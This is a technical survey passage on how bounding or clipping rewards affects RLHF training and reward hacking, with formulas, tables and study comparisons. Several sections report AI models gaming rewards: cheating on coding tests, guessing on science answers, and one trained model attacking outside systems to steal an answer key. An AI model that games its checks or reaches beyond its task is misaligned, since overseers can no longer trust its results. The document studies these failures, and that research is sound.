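A bound is much less effective against a preference for longer answers. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores the shorter one 1.0 and the longer one 1.6. With a ceiling at 5, clipping changes neither score. At β = 0.1, the optimum under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by exp(0.6/0.1), or about 400.

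PAR weakens this effect. If the shorter answer ties with the reference response, the rewards are 0.50 and 0.65, and the factor falls to about 4. But PAR would weaken a real advantage of 0.6 points just as much.

A ceiling on the reward stops the policy from gaining more through length once its answers reach the limit. However, the policy may reach the limit through length alone, and improving anything else would then not raise its reward. This is a realistic concern because the reward models of Zheng and colleagues and of Eisenstein and colleagues both gave higher scores to longer answers.

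Correcting such a bias requires information about length. Researchers have tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model, to penalise length, and to divide the reward by length. These corrections can fail on other kinds of padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues took a length penalty and length normalisation from Singhal and colleagues (2023) and tested them on correct solutions padded with repetition. When they repeated the last sentence enough times, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both methods.

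### Wrong answers that earn the maximum

Pass/fail rewards are bounded by construction, so they directly test what a bound can achieve. Yang and colleagues explain that many mathematics and programming tasks now use rules instead of a learned reward model. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. The response receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

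A pass/fail reward cannot be extreme, and no transform can make it safer. Clipping, normalising or squashing it only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, so a response that passes without doing the task still gets the same reward as one that passes by doing it. If reward hacking depended on extreme scores, it should not occur with pass/fail rewards.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on example solutions and then with pass/fail rewards, and measured how often they cheated on new programming tasks. Among answers to LeetCode problems that passed the visible tests, the cheating rate was 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for both Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B. The rates were higher on HumanEval, where the problems are easier both to solve and to cheat on successfully.

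Splitting a judgment into several yes/no questions doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific tasks, with a language model checking each response against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the training reward rose sharply, while the score from a panel of reference judges improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers measured exploitation as the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. A stronger checker reduced this share but did not eliminate it. Because the measure requires unanimous rejection, it probably underestimates the true rate.

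At a much larger scale, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained an Anthropic model on 80 hackable environments. The model learned to hack the rewards. In simulated security tests, it also attacked systems outside the task to get the answer key, which it had never done before this training. Because they chose the environments for their flaws, the experiment shows what can happen when many rewards are faulty but does not measure how often it happens in a normal run.

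*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures a reason for such behaviour on science questions. If only the final answer counts, guessing and then checking is always better than giving up, and a derived answer earns the same reward as one found by searching.

### Why passing and being right can come apart

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of hacking grows. They assume that the automatic check accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The expected reward is then p, the probability that the check accepts a response, and it does not depend on q, the share of accepted responses that are hacks.

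They let the policy follow the exact gradient of the reward and find that q grows when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses, respectively. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also raises the probability of hacks relative to correct responses. The second term is never negative. If the directions are fixed, it grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

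The simplest case has one response of each kind, each with its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the share of hacks grows if it is already above one half. Suppose the policy starts with 10% correct responses, 20% hacks and 70% rejected responses. Both accepted kinds become more common at first, but correct responses peak at about 17%, and hacks then start to displace them. By the time the check accepts 98% of responses, only 9% are correct, and this share keeps falling towards zero. True quality rises and then falls, as in overoptimisation, although no reward exceeds 1.

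A KL penalty changes the outcome in this example but does not solve the problem. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities at the optimum, so hacks remain two-thirds of the accepted responses, and at most a third of all responses can be correct.

Moya and colleagues also prove that hacks cannot be identified from the training record alone. A record containing only prompts, responses, pass/fail results and quantities computed from them would be the same whether the accepted responses were all correct or included hacks. Therefore, no method that uses only this record can guarantee that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses. The proof does not rule out that a person or another model could recognise a hack by reading the response, since their judgement would add information about correctness.

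Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses and use the correctness labels to correct the policy update. In their language-model experiment, the pass rate rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this trend. The method requires reliable labels, and the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty reward.

Developers can also choose training tasks that make hacking less likely. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the training recipe can greatly change when and how much the same starting model hacks. It predicts before training which prompts will contribute most to hacking. In later runs, using these predictions to change the selection of prompts delayed hacking and improved performance on the actual tasks.

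## Whether bounding corrects the reward or steadies the optimiser

A bounded reward can improve a fine-tuned model in two ways. It can correct the objective by reducing the incentive to write responses that the reward model overrates, or it can keep the critic and the policy updates from becoming unstable. If a bound corrects the reward, the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) should improve, and the gain should remain when the training method has no critic. If a bound mainly steadies the optimiser, it should prevent late failures but change the best checkpoint little.

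### Stability that did not last

In the earliest relevant experiments, from 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried the common PPO tricks on 7-billion-parameter models with 28,000 prompts. To spot failing runs, they tracked the KL divergence and the length and perplexity of the responses. Perplexity is low when the policy is sure of each next token, and in runs that collapsed it fell as the responses grew longer.

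Dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread made no visible difference. Normalising and clipping them helped, and with δ = 0.3 training looked stable for a time. But the warning signs kept growing slowly, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that this run would also collapse if it continued.

Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, gave lasting stability. The entropy bonus itself had to be clipped, and changing the clipping threshold by 10% made training fail, so the paper recommends the KL penalty. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, responses improved markedly while the policy stayed very close to the reference policy. Changing PPO's ratio-clipping limit had little effect.

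Operations on the advantages also interfered with operations on the critic's loss, and Zheng and colleagues advise against mixing several kinds of normalisation and clipping. Training with PPO-max, their final recipe, stayed stable for 10,000 steps. In English, human raters preferred its harmlessness responses to the starting model's by 62% to 5%, and its helpfulness responses by 44% to 30%. PPO-max also pre-trains the critic and adds ordinary language-model training, so we can infer little about the clip's effect from these figures.

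A short calculation shows why a clip and a KL penalty work well together. A policy that does at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy must gain at least β·KL in average reward. If all rewards lie in an interval of length B, it can gain at most B, so

KL ≤ B/β.

With rewards clipped to ±0.3 and a KL penalty of β = 0.05, any policy more than 12 nats from the reference policy scores worse than the reference itself, because the reward can rise by at most 0.6 and the penalty exceeds that beyond 12 nats. This limit requires both the penalty and the clip, since without the clip a high enough reward could outweigh the penalty at any distance. The limit holds even if the clip range shifts during training, as in PPO-max, because it depends only on the width of the range.

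### A head-to-head comparison

Fu and colleagues compared nine treatments of the reward in the same set-up. They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for one epoch of PPO with β = 0.005. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in about 70% of test pairs.

Five treatments changed the score. Two were PAR and the log-sigmoid. The other three used running statistics: one normalised the reward by its mean and standard deviation, one clipped it to within one standard deviation of the mean, and one rescaled it to (r − min)/(max − min). Three more treatments changed the reward model: weight averaging (WARM), a penalty on large values during its training, and ODIN, a method for removing the preference for long answers (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *ODIN: Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF*).

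DeepSeek-V3 judged the final policies on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measured how often DeepSeek-V3 chose the policy's response over the starting model's, corrected for length. For MT-Bench, it rated responses out of 10.

| Treatment | Length-controlled win rate, % | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Clip at one running standard deviation | 0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
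| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Penalty on large values | 0 | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| ODIN | 0 | 1.36 | 3,672 |

The failures were severe. In one example from training on the raw reward, a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, and the policy produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

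Fu and colleagues trained the three best methods for a second epoch. The win rates of WARM and min–max rescaling declined, while PAR's stayed comparatively high. WARM avoided the worst failures within one epoch without a bound, so a bound isn't necessary for that.

### Why the moving clip failed

Fu and colleagues found that clipping at a running standard deviation did no better than using the raw reward, but capping the raw reward at 5 improved the win rate. The cap also lowered the proxy reward, and increasing the KL penalty had much the same effects.

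They don't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that the clip range, as in PPO-max, rises with the policy's scores. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the running statistics keep up with them. The table shows what share of responses would still earn more from a slightly higher score:

| Average score | Fixed ceiling of 5 | Clip at one running standard deviation |
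|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 68% |
| 5 | 50% | 68% |
| 7 | 2% | 68% |

PPO-max combines the moving range with a stronger KL penalty. In the comparison, the clipped rewards covered two standard deviations and β was 0.005. If the standard deviation was 1, the formula above gives a limit of 400 nats, which is too loose to protect the policy.

Min–max rescaling keeps the differences between scores in proportion, so its success needs a different explanation. If the lowest and highest scores so far are 20 points apart, it divides every reward by 20, which has the same effect on the optimum as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that the raw reward also did better at β = 0.1. Dividing by a standard deviation of 2 would raise the effective β only to 0.01.

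PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the score. PAR's slope is 0.25 at a tie with the reference response and 0.045 three points above it, so the fixed β of 0.005 acts like 0.02 at first and 0.11 later. Some of PAR's advantage might come from this stronger penalty, but the comparison can't show whether it does because the raw reward had the same β as every other treatment. A fairer test would tune β separately for each treatment.

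The choice of β may also explain the poor result for the log-sigmoid, which had beaten the raw reward at every KL distance in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The weakest penalty they used with it for helpfulness was about 0.02, four times the value here, though the scales of the two reward models may differ. Unlike PAR, the log-sigmoid stays steep below the reference and has no lower limit. Its weaker result therefore fits either explanation, because the steep slope strengthens the reward's effect relative to the KL penalty, and without a lower limit very low scores can still disturb the critic.

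### What a bound does for the critic

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic. The critic learns to predict the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, and large rewards make returns more variable. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The variance of a quantity in an interval of length B is at most B²/4, so

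Var(return) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

This bound is very loose. It equals one million with γ = 0.999, the value used in the paper's experiments, and with γ = 1, a common choice for text, the argument gives no bound. But because the reward model scores only the finished response, a PAR return lies between 0 and 1 if we ignore the KL terms, so its variance is at most 0.25 whatever γ is. For raw scores between −10 and 10, the limit would be 100.

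A bound makes rewards easier for the critic to predict because it shrinks the outliers relative to the ordinary scores. Lower variance alone isn't enough, since dividing all rewards by 100 would reduce the variance without making them any easier to predict. Suppose the critic predicts the reward of a response that ties with the reference. On the raw scale, the squared error is 1 if the response scores 1 point above the reference and 400 if it scores 20 points above. With PAR the errors are 0.053 and 0.25, so the outlier counts less than five times as much as the ordinary response.

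The training curves are consistent with this account, since the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. But part of that difference arises only because smaller rewards give smaller squared errors.

Fu and colleagues also tried σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred reward, and its results are hard to explain through the critic alone. Like PAR, this curve stays between 0 and 1, so the same guarantee applies to the critic. But its slope is almost zero at the start and reaches 0.75 when the response is three points above the reference, where PAR's slope is 0.045. The policy improved slowly at first and later began to hack the reward. Bounding the reward is therefore not enough, and it also matters at which scores the curve is steepest.

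### Training without a critic

GRPO has no critic, so it can be used to test the explanation. In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the raw reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four base models and three training methods. The third method, advantage actor–critic (A2C), has a critic like PPO's but no ratio clipping. GPT-5-nano judged responses to up to 256 test prompts. The table shows the outcomes with the raw reward, and PAR's final win rates where Fu and colleagues reported them. "Hacking" means that the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell or did not change, and "collapse" means an abrupt breakdown.

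| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking | Hacking, then collapse to 40% (PAR: 74%) | Mostly stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse to 0% | Hacking, then collapse to 0% | Mild hacking |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse (PAR: above 60%) | Stable | Hacking, down to 52% (PAR: 62%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Stable | Stable, little gain | Stable, 84% (PAR: 81%) |

Four of the eight runs with a critic collapsed, and none of the four GRPO runs did. PAR prevented every collapse. In some of these collapses, the proxy reward fell along with the win rate. With Gemma2-2B and A2C, for example, the proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate declined, then dropped to about 1.7. Reward error can explain the rise but not the drop, because a policy that successfully exploits reward error would keep its high score. The drop is a failure of the optimiser, and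 this is the strongest evidence that bounding the reward steadies training.

The Llama run with GRPO suggests that PAR also somewhat reduces reward hacking itself. With the raw reward, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. With PAR, the same pattern was milder, and the win rate ended about ten percentage points higher. GRPO has no critic to stabilise, so PAR must have helped in another way, but it didn't stop the hacking.

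The GRPO results don't isolate the critic's role, because group normalisation partly undoes PAR's flattening, which could also explain why PAR has a smaller effect there. A cleaner test would use a method with neither a critic nor group normalisation.

Qwen3-4B never collapsed, and PAR made little difference to it. Under GRPO, the raw reward did three points better, but with 256 prompts that gap could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues suspect this model's earlier reasoning training made it less sensitive to the form of the reward.

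The PAR paper also acknowledges that the method has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. This favours the view that bounding mainly steadies training, since a real correction of the reward should raise that peak. In practice, PAR helps mainly by making the timing of early stopping less critical. The win rate was still high when the reward levelled off, so developers could stop there without repeated evaluations.

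DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor a critic, was a strong competitor. With Llama, for instance, it beat both rewards under A2C and GRPO, reaching about 74% against 62% for PAR under GRPO. On preference data like this, training without a critic may therefore be the best way to avoid critic instability.

Most of these results rely on language models as judges. To check the judging, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons from the PAR run with Gemma2-2B. Their ratings gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, and each researcher agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three-quarters of the pairs. The check didn't include policies trained on the raw reward, which are more likely to produce unusual text. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and all the data were dialogues.

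### Correcting a known error instead

If reward hacking mostly takes one known form, developers can correct for it directly. *ODIN* does this for length, and its experiments also test what clipping and other tuning can achieve without that correction.

Judges such as GPT-4 tend to favour longer answers, so a higher win rate can itself result from hacking. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore ran many training settings and plotted each policy's score against its average response length. For each length, they looked at the best score any run had reached. A method counts as better only if it scores higher at a similar length.

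They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 7,494 prompts and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the starting model's on 300 test prompts. The PPO search covered up to 324 combinations of settings:

- A stronger KL penalty stopped responses from growing, but it also kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its score. With reward clipping switched on, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.
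- A tighter limit in PPO's ratio clipping raised the best scores by about 2.5 points without reward clipping. With reward clipping, limits of 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2, so there was no clear rule.
- Training on more responses from an older copy of the policy did not help, although one might expect that copy to hack less.
- Some reward ceilings gave better scores than no ceiling at lengths close to the starting model's, but finding them took tuning.
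- Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for every token improved the results, though less than ODIN did.

Reward clipping also helped ReMax, which has no critic and doesn't normalise rewards within groups. ReMax uses the reward of the policy's most likely response as its baseline. This setup comes close to the cleaner test described above, and it shows that clipping can help without stabilising a critic. But clipping also limits the size of ReMax's policy updates, so the gain doesn't prove that clipping corrected the reward. A limit of ±1 was too tight and kept the policy from learning from its better responses.

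ODIN changes the reward model instead. Two linear layers, or heads, read the same internal features and produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. During reward-model training, their sum has to predict people's preferences. An extra loss,

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

pushes the correlation of the quality score with length towards zero and that of the length score towards one. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they rely on different features. Policy training then uses only r_Q.

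This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, at little cost in accuracy:

| Share of test pairs ranked correctly | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| People preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN only partly corrects the reward model's preference for longer responses. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model and about 73% for ODIN (both calculated from the table). ODIN measures correlation over a whole batch of prompts, so its quality score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

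Policies trained with ODIN nevertheless scored higher than the tuned alternatives at almost every length, with both PPO and ReMax. Eight students also preferred ODIN's responses when rating policies with similar average response lengths. This is good evidence that correcting a known error in the reward can achieve more than tuning the clipping threshold.

ODIN did much worse in the study by Fu and colleagues, where it won no comparisons and produced the longest responses. The two studies used different models, data and settings, and Fu and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty than most runs in the original study. ODIN may have failed partly because r_Q has no upper limit, so the policy can keep exploiting any errors that remain in r_Q. The extra loss also removes the correlation with length only on responses like those in the preference data. Neither study combined ODIN with PAR, although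 the two methods are compatible.

### Image generators and direct gradients

Image generators provide another test, because many methods for fine-tuning them have no critic. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. The reward model is itself a neural network, so one can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, then propagate that gradient back to the generator's weights without needing a critic to estimate which changes would help.

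Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained a reward model on 137,000 comparisons of images and introduced a method of this kind, reward feedback learning (ReFL). In each update, ReFL

1. removes noise for at least 30 of the 40 steps without recording gradients,
2. takes one more step with gradients on and predicts the finished image from it,
3. scores that image and adjusts the generator through this last step.

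Before about step 30, the scores of partly finished images did not reliably separate good results from bad ones. Always using the last step made training unstable, so ReFL picks one of the late steps at random.

Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), also from 2023, scores the finished image and follows the gradient back through many of the steps that produced it. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DRaFT reduces the large amount of memory this requires by training small adapters and recomputing intermediate results when needed. *ImageReFL* (2025) notes that most methods in this family also save memory by freezing the weights during the early steps.

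A ceiling acts differently on a direct gradient than on a policy gradient. The gradient of min(r, c) is the gradient of r while the score r is below the ceiling c, and zero above it. Suppose four images score 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and the ceiling is 2. With a direct gradient, only the first two images push the generator towards higher scores. A policy-gradient method would use the clipped scores 0.5, 1, 2 and 2. With their mean as the baseline, the last two images would each have an advantage of 0.625, so training would still make images like them more likely.

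With direct gradients, an image stops contributing to training once its score reaches the ceiling. A sigmoid has a similar but more gradual effect because it multiplies each image's gradient by the slope of the curve, which flattens at high scores. There is no group normalisation step to restore the lost differences afterwards. But the same weights generate every image, so updates from low-scoring images can still raise the scores of images above the ceiling.

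ReFL passes the score through a rectifier (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The formula in the main text of *ImageReward* omits the minus sign on the score and any ceiling. For the loss to fall as the score r rises, it would need a form such as max(0, c − r), whose gradient is zero when r is above the ceiling c. To prevent rapid overfitting, Xu and colleagues also give the reward loss a small weight and keep training the generator on ordinary captioned images. This serves a similar purpose to a KL penalty.

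People preferred ReFL's images to those of the original generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 58.8% of comparisons on prompts from real users. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rectifier from that of the ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much a ceiling contributes.

Direct gradients also carry a greater risk of reward hacking, according to *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025). A likely reason is that the gradient indicates which changes to an image raise the score, including ones people wouldn't notice or like. The paper also notes that these methods need a differentiable reward, which excludes pass/fail checks such as whether an image contains the requested objects.

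### Failures that a ceiling would not prevent

Another method in the study by Xu and colleagues, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), shows the limits of bounding more clearly. RAFT generates images, selects those that the reward model ranks highest and trains the generator on them. Only the ranking matters, so passing the scores through a sigmoid would not change which images are selected. Yet the win rate against the original generator fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and the limited quality of the generated images, so reward error may be only part of the cause, but the decline did not depend on extreme scores.

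The other method multiplies each image's training loss by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the image's reward. It won only 39.5% of comparisons with the original generator. Xu and colleagues point out that poor images still receive positive weights, so the generator keeps learning from them. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.3 both make their images more likely, while subtracting the mean of 0.6 would give 0.3 and −0.3, making the second image less likely. The bounded reward in PAR avoids this problem because the critic or the group mean serves as a baseline.

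Group-relative methods such as GRPO also magnify small score differences when used to train image generators. Suppose four images for the same prompt score 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99. Normalisation gives them advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Scores of 1.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the best image to the worst 51% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. The first group therefore influences the update as much as the second, even though it contains almost no information about quality.

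This matters because image reward models make many mistakes. ImageReward agreed with people on 65.1% of test pairs, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be reward error. A ceiling doesn't help because none of the scores is extreme, and PAR doesn't help much. Adding a constant to the standard deviation before dividing would help more. With a constant of 0.1, the best image's advantage falls to 0.18 in the first group but stays at 1.16 in the second.

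## What still holds when prompts and responses shift

Researchers still dispute whether a bound on the reward also protects the policy on text outside the reward model's training data. This text can be new prompts or new kinds of responses to familiar prompts, which *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls prompt shift and response shift. In theory, a bound gives some protection against response shift and none against prompt shift. Researchers have measured how both shifts affect reward models, but have hardly tested whether a bound helps.

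### Three sources of error

Tang and colleagues ask how far a policy's measured objective can be from its true one. The measured objective is an average over n prompts with K responses each. Every response contributes its proxy reward minus β times its log-ratio, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), clipped to the range from −τ to τ. The true objective uses the true reward, the exact KL divergence and the whole distribution of prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two is at most the sum of three terms:

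| Source of error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ)·[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))] |
| Reward shift | C·ε |
| KL clipping | β times the average amount by which the size of the log-ratio exceeds τ |

Here C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the root-mean-square reward error on the reward model's training data.

With 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, δ = 0.05, β = 0.05 and τ = 10, the sampling error is at most 0.14. If ε is 0.1 and C is 3, the reward-shift error is at most 0.3. If one response in ten exceeds the clipping limit, by 5 nats on average, clipping adds at most 0.025. These bounds add up to about 0.47, for a reward between 0 and 1. Using a hundred times as many prompts would cut the sampling term to 0.014 but leave the other two unchanged.

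The bound on the middle term has a short proof. The exact KL penalty is the same in both objectives, so it cancels and leaves the average reward error on the policy's responses. This equals an average over the reward model's training data, with each error multiplied by the ratio of the probability of that prompt and response under the policy to their probability in the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most Cε, where C is the root mean square of the ratios and ε is the root mean square of the errors.

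The limit is reached only if the errors are largest exactly where the policy has moved most. Optimisation tends to cause this because it favours overrated responses, but a policy can also move for good reasons. If it starts every answer with "Certainly", which the reference policy does 1% of the time, C rises to 10 even though the habit is harmless. With ε = 0.1, the limit is then 1, the largest possible error on this scale, so the theorem no longer constrains the error. Developers also can't determine ε from their preference data, because comparisons don't reveal the true reward.

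Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use a different method to reach a related result. They assume a linear reward model and a condition on how well the data cover its features, and prove that the generalisation error of the policy that performs best on the training sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As Tang and colleagues point out, that analysis treats the KL penalty as exact, so it has no clipping term.

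### New prompts and new responses

C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor compares the prompts in use with those in the preference data. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 20% of the prompts in use, and the mix is otherwise unchanged, the factor is

√(0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99) ≈ 2.2.

If they make up only 0.01% of the labelled prompts, the factor is 20. If the preference data contain none of them, the factor is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

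The policy factor compares the policy with the reference policy in the same way for each prompt and takes the largest value. It equals √(1 + χ²) for that prompt, so a χ² penalty limits it more directly than a KL penalty does.

To lower the prompt factor, developers have to label prompts closer to the ones users will send. No change to the policy or its reward can lower that factor. Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses helps reduce the policy factor.

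### What clipping the log-ratio does

In this theory, clipping applies to the log-ratio, not the reward. Lowering the clipping threshold τ makes the measured average less noisy but adds a bias that sampling more responses does not remove. With β = 0.05 and τ = 10, a response whose log-ratio is 30 is penalized 0.5 points instead of the 1.5 it would receive without clipping, and moving further from the reference policy does not increase the penalty.

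Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that minimises the total error limit. Let α be the expression in square brackets in the sampling term. Raising τ by a small amount h increases the sampling term by 2βαh and lowers the clipping term by βh times the share of responses whose log-ratio exceeds τ in absolute value. The two changes cancel when that share equals 2α.

For 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05,

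α = √(4.38/2,000) + √(4.38/8,000) ≈ 0.047 + 0.023 = 0.070,

so the rule is to clip the 14% of responses with the largest log-ratios. With 10,000 prompts it clips only 4.4%. Since β cancels, the rule is the same for a strong and a weak penalty.

The rule sets τ to minimise a limit on measurement error, and that value may not suit training. With four responses per prompt and fewer than 20 prompts, the rule sets τ to zero, which would remove the KL penalty. The limit also assumes that τ was fixed before the sample was seen, so Tang and colleagues call it a heuristic to set τ from the same batch.

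When developers use the same prompts to choose the best of 20 fixed checkpoints, the sampling term is about a third larger under a version of the theorem for chosen policies. If every response takes the same compute, the limit is lowest with one response per prompt, because additional responses cannot make up for too few prompts. If reading a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing a response, four responses per prompt is best. This advice applies only to measuring a policy, since training with GRPO requires groups of responses to each prompt.

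### What a bounded reward adds

The theory assumes that the true reward and the proxy reward both lie between 0 and 1, and the proof does not compare bounded rewards with unbounded ones. The 1 in the factor 1 + 2βτ comes from this assumption. For a reward with a range of B, the factor would be B + 2βτ. Dividing every reward by ten would make B smaller, but it would also divide the real differences in quality by ten.

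A bound does have one useful consequence for the policy factor, which follows from the optimum under the KL penalty. The ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy is exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. If all the rewards for a prompt lie between m and m + B, the numerator is at most exp((m + B)/β) and Z is at least exp(m/β). So

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(B/β).

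The squared ratio averaged over the reference policy's responses equals the ratio averaged over the new policy's responses. This average can't exceed the largest ratio, which is at most exp(B/β). The policy factor is the square root of the average, so it is at most exp(B/2β).

For B = 1, as with PAR, and a reward model with ε = 0.1, the limits are:

| β | Policy factor at most | Reward-shift error at most, if the prompts match |
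|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.005 | e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³ | no useful limit |

Errors on this scale can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is informative only in the first row. That requires a β above about 0.22, more than ten times the values that worked best for InstructGPT. The guarantee is therefore uninformative at β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used to compare reward treatments.

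The derived limit is not far from the true worst case. At β = 0.1, the policy factor can reach about 74, half the limit. This happens when one in 22,000 reference responses earns the full reward and the rest earn none, because the optimal policy then produces these rare responses half the time.

The policy factor has no such limit when the reward is unbounded. If the reference policy's scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the factor is infinite at β = 1.5. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation s, it is exp(s²/2β²), which is e⁵⁰ for s = 1 and β = 0.1. Raising β to 0.32 reduces this to about 148, the same as the limit for a bounded reward at β = 0.1. A stronger penalty can therefore limit the factor as well as a bound does when scores are ordinary and light-tailed, but the bound works without any assumption about the distribution.

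These results apply only to the exact optimum. A policy that is partway through training, or that an imperfect optimiser has moved away from the optimum, can have a larger factor. Resetting the reference policy also loosens the limit, to exp(tB/2β) after t rounds of exact optimisation.

### How reward models do on unfamiliar text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured prompt and response shifts separately. They took an OpenAssistant reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

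| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy, % | Calibration error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar responses reduced the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as unfamiliar prompts did. This is likely because both responses answer the same prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt affects both scores in much the same way, and the model can still score the better-written summary higher.

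A bounded reward would not have corrected these mistakes, since it limits the effect of a wrong ranking without changing the order.

The calibration figures matter more for PAR, which levels off too early if the reward model is overconfident. If the whole 20% calibration error on translated responses is overconfidence, the model's average confidence is 86% but its accuracy is only 66%, so its score gaps are nearly three times too large.

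LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by replacing, inserting or deleting words at random. With few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration became better than on clean text. This is a problem for fine-tuning, because a policy that moves gradually away from the reward model's training data spends much of its training at distances where the reward model is overconfident. However, as LeVine and colleagues acknowledge, random word changes are only a crude approximation of what an optimiser does.

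They also tried to detect the shift from the scores alone, using the quantity −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) for a pair of responses. A high value marks the pair as unfamiliar. The detector ranked a pair with translated responses as less familiar than an English pair 73% of the time, and a pair with a translated prompt 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector is poorly suited to reward-guided fine-tuning because the value falls as the scores rise. A policy that exploits the reward model gets high scores, so its responses would look more familiar as the hacking got worse.

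### Responses from newer models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a more realistic shift than translation, the arrival of better models. The researchers trained three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to judge which of two answers is better. The training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma-2-9B, and the test answers came from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma-3-12B. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the right choice did not depend on taste.

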